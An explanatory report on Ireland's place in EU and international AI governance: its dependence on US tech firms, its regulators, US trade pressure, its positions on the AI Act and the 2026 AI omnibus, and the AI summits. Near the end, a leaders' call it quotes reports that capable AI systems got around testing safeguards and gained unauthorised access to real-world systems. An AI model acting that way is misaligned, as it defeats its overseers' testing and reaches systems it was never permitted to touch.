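# Ireland in international AI governance and its 2026 EU Council Presidency

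## What Ireland has at stake between Brussels and Washington

As one of the 27 member states of the European Union, Ireland has a vote on the EU's laws on artificial intelligence. From 1 July to 31 December 2026 it also chairs the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate. Its position is unusual because many of the US technology companies subject to these laws run their European business from Ireland, pay a large part of its corporate tax and answer first to Irish regulators. Since 2025 the US government has fought EU digital rules with threats of tariffs, trade investigations and visa bans. An Irish minister who takes a position on one of those rules is therefore addressing both the EU and the US, and Ireland's prosperity depends on both.

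### How the EU makes law and what the chair can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally starts the process of making an EU law by sending a draft to the Council and the directly elected European Parliament. Each works out its own amendments. In the Council, diplomats and then ministers negotiate a common position, called the Council mandate. This usually requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Negotiators for the three institutions then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Council and Parliament vote on it. Tax proposals, however, need the agreement of every member state, so any one of them can block a proposal.

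The Presidency of the Council passes to a new country every six months. This is Ireland's eighth turn, according to *What are Ireland’s priorities for its Presidency of the Council* (2026) from EPRS, the Parliament's research service. Irish ministers and officials chair most Council meetings, plan the agenda, draft compromises and speak for the Council in trilogues. They cannot propose laws, and Ireland's vote carries no extra weight. Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda is Really Set*, likened the job to chairing a board meeting and stressed how much of the agenda a Presidency inherits. Other governments expect the chair to act as an honest broker. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s time in EU hot seat*, this means representing the view of the 27 even where the Irish government disagrees with it. Ireland can still influence timing and drafting, by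 choosing which laws get a meeting each month and whose wording goes into the text that other governments then have to amend.

(The European Council, where heads of government meet, is a separate body. It has a standing president, António Costa, who comes into the story below.)

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to risk. It bans some uses and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assist the police. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify this and other digital laws with a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act, the AI omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The data omnibus, which Ireland inherited as chair of the Council, would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, as well as rules on cookies and incident reporting. The GDPR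 affects AI because developers train their models partly on what people have written and posted.

### Tax, jobs and headquarters

Ireland collected €28.1 billion in corporation tax in 2024. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, estimated that two companies paid about €11 billion of that, almost 40 per cent, and that a third brought the share to 46 per cent of corporation tax, as reported in The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). The council did not name the companies, but RTÉ, the public broadcaster, understood them to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly. Corporation tax almost doubled between 2021 and 2024, even excluding Apple's back taxes, and the council attributed most of the rise to the same three companies.

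Figures for jobs and offices are less reliable. The Next Web's *Ireland takes the EU presidency with Big Tech paying 40 per cent* repeated the commonly cited ones in June 2026, writing that 16 of the world's 20 largest technology firms reportedly have operations in Ireland and that more than 100,000 people work in the sector. *Regulating for Europe's digital future*, an earlier white paper from the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, a US business lobby, counted 950 US companies in the country, including nine of the ten largest US technology firms. The trade body Technology Ireland estimates that the digital sector makes up 13 per cent of GDP, and the U.S. Commerce Department's *Ireland Country Commercial Guide* repeats this figure. US investors hold some €800 billion in Ireland, more than investors from any other country, according to an Irish Central Statistics Office figure cited in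 *Ireland's Digital Tightrope*, an essay for the Washington think tank CEPA by Lucinda Creighton, a former Irish minister for European affairs.

The government wants AI to add to this. In February 2026 the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, opened a new Apple building, put the company's Irish workforce at 5,500 and welcomed its plan for a second site, in Dublin (Martin, 2026, *Speech by Taoiseach Micheál Martin Apple Cork Campus Expansion*). A day earlier the government had approved a national strategy to make the country "a global hub for AI innovation and adoption". Public money is also going into computing. Martin promised start-ups, small firms and public bodies access to advanced computers through an Irish branch of the EU's "AI factory" scheme (*Speech by Taoiseach Micheál Martin on the occasion of Microsoft Next40*). Electricity may limit these plans more than regulation does.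 In its guide, the Commerce Department counted 82 data centres in Ireland, the great majority run by US operators, and warned that limits on new grid connections until 2028 had made further investment uncertain.

The companies' leverage depends on how easily they could leave. Carolan (2026), in *Why Ireland is at the Center of the Transatlantic Battle*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press, notes that technology companies are more mobile than drug companies, which cannot easily move a high-tech factory out of County Cork. But the technology companies would be leaving a base inside the EU's single market, and access to that market is a large part of why they came.

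### Why Irish regulators go first

A company with a base in one EU country can sell its services in all 27, and under several EU laws its home country's regulator supervises it on behalf of the rest. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, this "country of origin" principle made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Twitter, now X. The DPC grew from 85 staff then to 251 by 2025, but it is still a small office for policing much of the world's largest advertising and social media business.

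The DPC has fined Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, WhatsApp, X and other companies under the GDPR. By the middle of 2026 its penalties totaled more than €4 billion, which Scott noted was by far the highest total of any data protection authority in the EU. A continuing complaint is that the DPC took years to reach that total. Its defenders answer that its decisions have to survive judicial review in Irish courts, where rich companies often challenge them. Critics say it is too cautious and point out that one of its commissioners, Niamh Sweeney, used to be a senior official at Meta. EDRi, a network of digital rights campaigners, went further in *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU’s fightback*, arguing that lenient regulation had drawn companies to Ireland as strongly as its low tax rate and English-speaking workforce.

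The €4 billion in fines shows that Ireland does enforce the GDPR, but it is weaker evidence of strict enforcement than it appears. The DPC supervises most of the biggest companies, so its total should be the largest however strict it is. According to Carolan, two-thirds of its GDPR decisions were also later overturned at EU level, often with a much higher penalty, so part of the total reflects pressure from others.

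Other member states acted on their suspicions when they negotiated the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, in the early 2020s. They voted to take the main supervisory role away from Ireland and give it to the Commission. Bennett, in *EU presidency is a chance for Ireland*, called this "an unprecedented and very public humiliation" and said it changed minds in government. Ireland gave its remaining DSA powers to a new media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, along with more money and political room than the DPC had. By February 2026, the new regulator had about 200 staff and faced at least 12 legal actions from technology companies, five of them from X.

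According to the U.S. Commerce Department, the DPC also gave Meta and X directions on how they could use Europeans' data to develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in July 2024 it issued general guidance on the subject.

### US pressure since 2025

In April 2025, with the EU and the United States close to a trade war, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU might retaliate with a levy on digital services' advertising revenue. Martin immediately responded, "We would resist that." He told The Irish Times that the tax would damage "a significant sector" in Ireland and that technology companies already angry about European regulation would take it as "petrol on fire" (*State resistant to European Union tax on US tech firms, says Taoiseach*, 2025). Simon Harris, then the trade minister, said Europe would negotiate from strength but that Ireland did not want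 matters to go that far.

When the EU fined Apple and Meta that spring, the White House responded more harshly, calling the fines a "novel form of economic extortion". *Ireland is Trump’s Trojan horse* (2025), a commentary from the Martens Centre, a centre-right think tank in Brussels, quoted the phrase and named Ireland as Washington's "friend" inside the EU.

In August the US State Department sent a note to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, urging Ireland to resist EU efforts to extend regulation of social media content and to keep oversight of hate speech with each member state. An editorial in The Irish Times (2025) responded that Ireland must preserve its own right to regulate. The request was odd because the regulator's job is to apply EU law, not negotiate it, but it shows that American officials saw Ireland as a way to influence EU policy.

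In early 2026, the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives singled out Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, for "harassing" American platforms as part of what it called a global campaign of censorship. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already threatened European regulators with visa restrictions and possible sanctions for "censoring Americans". Carolan described the Irish government's approach as saying as little as possible. When people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake nude images of real people, members of the government expressed horror at the "misuse" of the platform and called regulation something to "look at down the road". Carolan also expected anxiety in Dublin over whether President Trump would use the Taoiseach's annual St Patrick's Day visit to the White House in March 2026 to complain about Irish regulators.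 In his speech at Apple that February, Martin did not address the quarrel, but asked Europe to get "the balance right between stimulating innovation and regulation".

Trade then became the main source of US pressure. Under a deal reached in 2025, most EU goods pay a 15 per cent duty on entry to the United States. The deal came into force on 1 July 2026, by coincidence the day Ireland took over the Council presidency. A few days earlier, Trump had promised to put a 100 per cent tariff "immediately" on any country that taxed the digital services of US companies (*Trump rekindles his global trade war with 100% tariff threat*, The Irish Times, 2026). 25 members of Congress urged Trump on 21 July to open trade investigations into the EU's tech rules (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, Reuters, 2026).

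Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission found that Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel and travel services in search results and had stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. On 24 July Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American commerce. Reuters' *Trump says U.S. to launch EU probe over ‘illegal’ Google fine* (2026) quoted his post saying the EU would pay "a very big price". A trade lawyer's colleague told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that this kind of retaliation tends to hurt exporters who have nothing to do with technology (冯, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, 2026).

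The Irish exports at risk from US tariffs include whiskey and butter. In October, after Trump had publicly promised to lift the duty on Irish whiskey, Martin was promoting Ireland to American investors and hoping for the same relief for Kerrygold butter, according to Dorgan (2026), in *Trump's investment push hits Europe as Irish PM eyes next tariff break*. A fight over digital rules could therefore hurt Ireland both as host to the technology companies and as an exporter. An early draft of its Presidency programme accordingly referred to a "more ambitious and mutually beneficial" trading relationship with the United States.

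The idea of a digital tax returned in November 2026, when Costa proposed a 3 per cent levy on large technology companies' digital revenues, this time to pay for the EU's next seven-year budget. It would apply to firms with more than €750 million in annual revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe (Kitson, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026). The State Department rejected any such tax as unfair to American companies. France supported the levy and Germany was reportedly open to it, while Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands shared Ireland's reluctance. Martin told reporters in Brussels that the levy "flies in the face of the entire momentum towards increased European competitiveness" (NewsIreland.EU, *Taoiseach fights CAP cuts and rejects digital tax as farmers march*, 2026).

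Ireland's EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, had been more neutral in June, when he described taxes on digital services as "still in the mix" in the talks he was about to chair (Bloomberg Tax, *New Taxes for EU Budget ‘Still in the Mix,’ Irish Minister Says*, 2026). On 2 December he spoke against the tax, saying that damage to the ability of businesses to compete and employ people would be "self-defeating" (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2026). Three days later, news emerged that Ibec, the Irish employers' group, had written to Martin warning of a "severe risk" that the tax would provoke Trump. The columnist Cliff Taylor judged that keeping "both Boston and Berlin happy" was becoming hard to sustain (*Stuck between EU and US, Micheál Martin faces a tough choice*, 2026).

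### Does dependence make Ireland soft?

Irish ministers have described the role they want in two ways that are in tension. Byrne has said that Ireland must be "an honest broker", while Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, hoped that the Presidency's AI summit in Dublin would establish Ireland as "the bridge between Europe and the global tech sector". *Ireland's Upcoming EU Presidency Puts its Big Tech Dependence in Spotlight* (Carolan, 2026) sets the two statements side by side. Ireland would have to mediate among the member states without seeking anything for itself, while also conveying interests between Europe and the tech sector. Meta's submission before the Presidency asked Ireland to make use of its "unique relationship with the U.S." According to Creighton's summary, the government responded to such hopes by saying it would not use its American ties to shape outcomes.

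Ministers have also publicly endorsed both simpler rules and firm enforcement. In a speech at Microsoft in late 2025, Martin welcomed the Digital Omnibus, said that Ireland had "strongly encouraged an ambitious approach", and called the government deeply committed to its role in enforcing digital regulation. The draft Presidency programme described simplification as "better regulation, not deregulation". Claims about the government's motives come from commentators and critics. Carolan wrote of a "Faustian bargain", and an opposition politician accused Martin of not wanting to harm the relationship with big technology companies. Critics who want Ireland to step aside from technology files likewise attribute its conduct to the tax receipts.

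Martin said openly in April 2025 that Ireland opposed a digital tax because it would hurt an important Irish industry. Ireland has held that position since, through two proposals with different purposes, and it can veto such a tax. In February 2026 Harris, by then finance minister, said Ireland would support a multilateral agreement on taxing the digital economy if countries adopted it broadly, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Talks Digital Economy, Tax Simplification* (2026). That is a real commitment only if such an agreement is likely, and negotiators have been working on one since before 2020.

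Ireland has, however, pushed for and enforced EU rules on how companies behave. During its previous Presidency, in 2013, it drove the GDPR negotiations so hard that diplomats from other countries slept in tents to save time, and the EU's justice commissioner praised the effort. Coimisiún na Meán has opened a series of investigations into large platforms and is defending its powers in court while members of Congress denounce it. The DPC has fined companies whose jobs and taxes Ireland would very much like to keep.

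However, regulators are independent of ministers, so a DPC fine is weak evidence of what the cabinet wanted. Ministers' own decisions are better evidence. They have raised the DPC's budget steadily ("if not lavishly", in Bennett's words) and reformed its senior management. They also made children's safety online a priority of the Presidency, and Martin discussed an EU ban on social media for under-16s, which would hit Meta and TikTok, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. He went no further than calling six months a "challenging timeline" for it, according to The Irish Times' *Online safety for children and boosting security among Ireland’s EU presidency priorities* (2026).

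Ireland probably depends on both American companies and the EU. It needs the companies to stay, so it reliably opposes taxing them and willingly supports reducing their paperwork. But the companies came for access to the single market, and Ireland keeps its privileged role as their supervisor only as long as other member states trust it. They withdrew some of that trust over the DSA, and Irish enforcement became noticeably more serious afterwards.

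## Ireland's positions on the AI Act and its simplification

Ireland first took a position on EU AI law in 2020, before there was a draft to negotiate. That February, the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document, proposing binding rules for risky uses of AI. Ireland's Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation replied in June with *Ireland's National Submission to the Public Consultation on the EU White Paper* (2020), writing that the Commission "fails to provide a compelling case" for so much regulation. The department argued that many AI applications had barely reached the market, so there was little data to judge their risks. It preferred to learn step by step, for instance through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also warned that Britain, which had just left the EU, would probably choose lighter rules and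 compete for AI investment.

Irish officials wanted more regulation than the Commission did on some details. The White Paper would have treated an application as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. The officials objected that this would miss dangerous uses in supposedly safe sectors, and wanted the test to depend on the use alone. They suggested specific rules for the worst uses, possibly including biometric identification in public spaces. They asked for a precise definition of AI and said a law could distinguish machine learning from ordinary programming. They worried that product safety authorities lacked the skills to test AI, and proposed classing the AI that delivers and moderates online content as high-risk, which is surprising from the country that hosts Meta and TikTok. The final Act does not list that use as high-risk.

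### The joint papers of 2020

Ireland also worked through the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced member states that it helped to found in 2016. Ten members signed its *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020) on 22 June. Pat Breen, then a minister of state, signed for Ireland. In the short, general text, the signatories wanted a single market for AI and a risk-based approach, and promised to seek a joint position with other governments.

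In October, France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain joined the same ten member states in signing *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. Robert Troy, Breen's successor, signed for Ireland. *Innovative and Trustworthy AI* asked the Commission to make high-risk AI "the exception rather than the rule" and to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe. It supported new legislation only where existing law left a gap, and otherwise favoured self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label for trustworthy AI.

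It is a little odd that Troy signed the October joint paper, which included a label. Four months earlier, Irish officials had warned that a label would be "semantically empty" until there were standards to test products against, and that European standards were at least two years away. The warning about standards later proved very important. Governments sign joint papers because they accept the overall text, so the October paper is better evidence of what Ireland could accept than of what it would have written alone.

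### Negotiating the Act, 2021 to 2024

The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Irish enterprise department then asked companies and other interested groups for their views. Parliamentary scrutiny was slower. The Oireachtas' *Scrutiny of EU Legislative Proposals* (2021) shows that a committee still had the 2020 White Paper on its list that July.

In December 2022 the member states agreed their Council mandate. They narrowed the definition of AI, added a further test for classing a system as high-risk, eased the duties for high-risk systems and proposed a limited set of obligations for general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *EU Council formally adopts general approach to AI Act, eIDAS Regulation*. This is close to what the 14 governments had requested in 2020, but 13 of them were countries other than Ireland, so the result is weak evidence of Ireland's own influence.

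Ministers disclosed little more in parliament. In June 2023 the minister told the Oireachtas that Ireland "very much welcomes" the Act, that it should be flexible enough to last, and that officials were still refining the Irish position on the European Parliament's version. In October a minister told the Oireachtas that influencing the Act was a priority. In November, after four trilogue meetings, the Oireachtas heard that Ireland had been "an active participant in the negotiations at all levels" and had based its position on the national AI strategy and on what stakeholders said.

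Neither the June nor the November answer states what Ireland wanted on the definition of AI, high-risk duties, general-purpose models, biometric identification or enforcement. On the December 2022 mandate, the November answer says only that the Council had agreed it. Its closest statement to a view on general-purpose models, the large systems that can do many different tasks, is that the Act would "not regulate the technology but rather the use of the technology". The final Act regulates both, with a separate chapter of duties for the makers of such models that apply however customers use them. The 2020 submission therefore remains a fuller statement of Irish preferences than the ministers' two answers to parliament.

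Ireland was publicly enthusiastic about the outcome. When the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024, Dara Calleary, then minister of state for digital affairs, said he was "delighted that the EU are leading on regulating AI" (Government of Ireland, *Minister Calleary welcomes approval of AI legislation by European Parliament*). The Council adopted the Act on 21 May. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated the same day, asked which Irish authorities should enforce it.

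### The policing rules that do not bind Ireland

Parts of the Act do not fully apply in Ireland. Under Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, Ireland stays out of EU measures on justice and policing unless it chooses to join them. The constitution requires parliament to approve each decision to join, as a minister told the Oireachtas in May 2022. According to the IIEA's *Protocol 21 15 Years On*, Ireland and the United Kingdom sought the arrangement partly to protect free movement between the two countries and partly because both have common law systems and were wary of EU criminal law. Since Brexit, Ireland has been the only member state with this choice, as Denmark also has an opt-out but cannot opt in to individual measures.

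The text that applies the protocol to AI is recital 40 of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 40* reproduces. It lists these rules as not binding on Ireland:

- the ban on using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone (Article 5(1)(d))
- the ban on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions, so far as it covers police and criminal justice work (Article 5(1)(g))
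- the ban on live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement (Article 5(1)(h)), along with the safeguards for the permitted exceptions (Article 5(2) to (6))
- the duty to get authorisation before using AI to identify a suspect in recorded footage (Article 26(10)).

These rules rest on the EU's power to protect personal data, and Ireland is exempt from them only where it is also not bound by the EU rules on the police or judicial cooperation in question. If Ireland has joined a cooperation measure that requires compliance with the data rules, the Act's limits apply to work under that measure.

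Under the AI Act, police in Lyon could not run live facial recognition on cameras outside a football stadium to catch shoplifters. They could use it to look for a particular man wanted for armed robbery, but only if France had passed a law allowing such searches. They would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, in advance except in an emergency.

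In Dublin, neither the ban nor the requirement for approval from a judge or an independent authority would apply to the Garda Síochána, the national police, unless the search fell under an EU measure that Ireland had joined. The Oireachtas would decide whether to put similar rules in Irish law. The police would still need a basis in Irish law for the search and would have to respect data protection and human rights law. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems start, they would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it, because the Act separately requires both of public authorities that use such systems and recital 40 does not lift those duties. The company selling the system would have its own high-risk duties.

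A related bill, on police use of biometric tools, reached the Seanad, the upper house of the Oireachtas, in June 2026. Critics focused on the bill's term "biometric analysis". Senator Alice-Mary Higgins called it a way to "sidestep" EU legislation, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* dismissed the difference between biometric analysis and biometric identification as spurious. Recital 40 weakens this criticism where it relies on the Act's authorisation rule, but The Gist also points out that the Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, and that classification applies in Ireland.

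Ireland has also tried to influence how the policing rules work elsewhere. In January 2026 it led a group of governments that wrote to the Commission, asking it to take account of police uses, including biometric identification, in its guidelines on the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, reported that 23 member states backed the letter and did not want the guidelines to undermine law enforcement. This is a clearer position on biometrics than ministers gave parliament in 2023. Ireland's leading role is also striking because many of the Act's limits on police biometrics do not bind it.

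### From applying the rules to trimming them

Ireland chaired the D9+ in the first half of 2024 and described its aim as "a balanced approach to digital regulation", according to the Government of Ireland's *Calleary hosts major gathering of EU Digital Ministers* (2024). That April, twelve members signed the D9+ declaration *Effective and coherent digital regulation as a foundation for innovation and growth* (2024) in Dublin. At the time, they wanted to carry out the EU's new digital laws "effectively and coherently". Ireland took the declaration to a Council meeting in May, three days after the AI Act was adopted.

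Less than a year later, at a meeting in Amsterdam in March 2025, the group's ministers called for the EU to "simplify" and "deregulate" the digital sector, according to Agence Europe's *Thirteen EU member states want greater "simplification" and "deregulation" in digital sector*. In October Ireland's AI minister, Niamh Smyth, went to the group's meeting in Lisbon to stress "the importance of eliminating bureaucracy through pro-innovation regulation", in the words of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025). Martin said soon afterwards that Ireland had pressed for an ambitious Digital Omnibus.

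These are general statements, and other governments argued more openly for a delay. Poland used its Presidency in June 2025 to promote a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would postpone parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Denmark took up the idea during its own Presidency. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said companies lacked the guidelines and standards they needed, and asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" (interview in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). In its notes on the May 2026 deal, Ireland's enterprise department cited the same shortage as a key issue for member states and businesses.

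### Who handled the AI omnibus

Cyprus, which held the Presidency from January to June 2026, did nearly all of the Council's work on the AI omnibus.

| Date | Step | Presidency |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposal | Denmark |
| March 2026 | Council mandate | Cyprus |
| 7 May 2026 | Provisional deal with the Parliament | Cyprus |
| 13 May 2026 | Member states' ambassadors approve the deal | Cyprus |
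| 16 June 2026 | Parliament votes in favour | Cyprus |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts the law | Cyprus |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature | Ireland |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication | Ireland |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | Ireland |

The Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In mid-June, Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda*, still expected formal adoption to be one of the most urgent jobs Ireland would inherit. But ministers adopted the law in Luxembourg two days before Ireland took over, as the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms. Irish minister Thomas Byrne signed it for the Council because Ireland was then chair, though another Presidency had negotiated it.

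Irish ministers did support the deal. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said it "strikes a balance" between simplifying the Act and keeping safeguards, in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Provisional agreement reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Smyth especially welcomed its ban on AI tools that make fake intimate images and said Ireland had been "a strong and determined advocate" for it. That is a firmer line than the government took in public when the Grok scandal broke. Belgium gave stronger evidence of its determination by calling the ban a precondition for its support, in a statement for the minutes included in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The only other statement included is from the Commission, not Ireland.

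### What the law changed

The most important change delays the start of the high-risk duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Carolan's account, written before adoption, described a delay that depended on whether standards were available, but the final law fixes both dates without that condition.

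The new ban on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without explicit consent. A company breaks the ban by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by setting out to make the material. Companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 also have until 2 December to start marking their output as AI-made. Belgium regretted that delay because of the risk from deepfakes.

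Other amendments lighten or move duties:

- Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
- Small firms get simpler quality-management rules, and somewhat larger ones get lower caps on fines.
- AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main system and into the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

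One amendment matters particularly to Ireland. It makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office also takes over supervision of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities stay in charge in some cases. As with the DSA, the Commission will supervise much of what big companies based in Dublin do. This time, though, the change may suit the Irish government, because it spares Irish regulators some of the kind of work that other countries have criticised them for handling badly under the GDPR.

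### Were the standards a good enough reason?

A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty, such as making a system accurate and robust, into technical steps. A company that follows it can presume it complies with the law. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what is enough, and a regulator may later disagree. The EU's lawmakers, who include national governments, justified the delay by citing the late standards and the governments' own lateness in appointing national authorities. Ireland's AI regulation bill was still unfinished in June 2026.

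Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, helped lead its negotiations on the omnibus. In *Ireland's digital moment*, McNamara (2026) accepted the practical argument that industry could not reasonably comply when the standards did not exist. But he was sceptical of omnibus laws in general because they move fast and let lobbyists wear down protections in the name of simplification. He wrote that the result is sometimes weaker without being simpler. The Commission had also not assessed the impact of this omnibus.

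The case for delay is strong, because rules that nobody knew how to apply would have produced a lot of paperwork and probably not much safety. Irish officials had foreseen the problem in 2020, when they said that standards had to come before any label. But late standards explain only the new dates, not the separate regime for machinery or the softer duty on staff training. Those changes need their own justification, and an impact assessment would have been the place to give it.

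The delay also leaves people with less protection in the meantime. Someone whom a hiring system rejects in early 2027 can still rely on the GDPR and equality law, but the employer and the supplier do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight. Some systems will escape these duties for longer than the delay, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Further copies of the same model can also stay on sale. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold to private employers for years without meeting the duties, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

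The fixed dates prevent an open-ended wait, but the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission has already warned that its own August 2027 deadlines for explaining how the Act fits with product safety laws could make the guidance less reliable. If the standards are late again, governments will face the same argument for another delay.

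## Ireland at the AI summits, from Bletchley to Dublin

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of international AI summits, each of which produces a declaration. These declarations are much weaker than the AI Act because they have no penalties and no regulator. Ireland signed two of the first three. In September 2026 the Taoiseach signed a separate call for tighter control of the most capable models. Three weeks later his government hosted its own AI summit in Dublin, which was not part of the series and was mostly about business.

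### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It dealt with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Ireland, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, according to The Irish Times' *Global AI safety summit publishes Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Dara Calleary, then digital minister, represented Ireland.

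The signatories recognised that frontier models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm if people misused them or failed to control them. They promised to study these risks together and to base their national policies on them, but they set no limits on what companies could build.

The main practical result was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each participating country could nominate an expert to its advisory panel, and Ireland chose Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, then the state's main research funder. Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models. Ireland has no such institute, and the Commission's AI Office is responsible for evaluating general-purpose models under the AI Act. This is sensible for a small country, but it leaves Ireland with little expertise of its own to offer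 when governments discuss testing.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts with different signatories. Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, the day the Council adopted the AI Act. According to the copy published by the UK government, they wanted AI to be innovative and inclusive as well as safe, and promised to cooperate through bodies such as the UN and the OECD. Only the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the EU took part in the leaders' session, so Ireland was covered only through the EU.

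The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. They agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, which was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain signed in their own names, but Ireland did not.

### Paris and New Delhi

France named the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and broadened its subject. In the summit's statement, the signatories supported open AI models and stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Safety was now one of many qualities they said AI should have.

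Ireland was among the declaration's 61 signatories, along with China, France, Germany and India, according to The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI*. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned that too much regulation could "kill" the AI sector just as it was taking off. A British spokesperson cited "national interest", and the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

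Ireland therefore took a different position from the United States, whose companies it hosts, and from the United Kingdom, its nearest neighbour. Signing probably carried little political risk, because the two largest EU economies had also signed and the statement required nothing specific of any American company.

Ireland's DPC signed a separate joint declaration in Paris with the data protection authorities of Australia, South Korea, France and Britain, promising to promote "innovative and privacy-protecting" AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC signs Paris declaration on AI data* (2025). Britain's regulator signed even though its government had refused to sign a different Paris text.

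India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the third summit in a row without the word "safety" in its title.

### The September 2026 call

The strongest safety text that Ireland has signed came from outside the summit series. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Martin endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) printed in full. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

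- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

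This goes well beyond Bletchley, where governments had mostly agreed to study the problem. But the leaders did not specify who would make testing mandatory, and they asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission among the first signatories. The countries included Germany, Spain and Canada but not the United States, China, Britain or France, so most of the countries with leading AI developers were missing.

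### A summit about competitiveness

The International AI Summit took place at the Royal Dublin Society on 14 October 2026. It opened European AI Innovation Month, a programme of events organised with the Commission. Ireland's enterprise department ran the summit under the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *International AI Summit* website, it had three strands:

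- **Applied AI and sectoral value creation:** uses of AI in healthcare, finance, manufacturing, farming and public services.
- **Infrastructure:** computing power, chips, quantum technology, connectivity and sustainable energy.
- **The AI opportunity ahead:** AI agents, quantum-enabled systems and changes to work.

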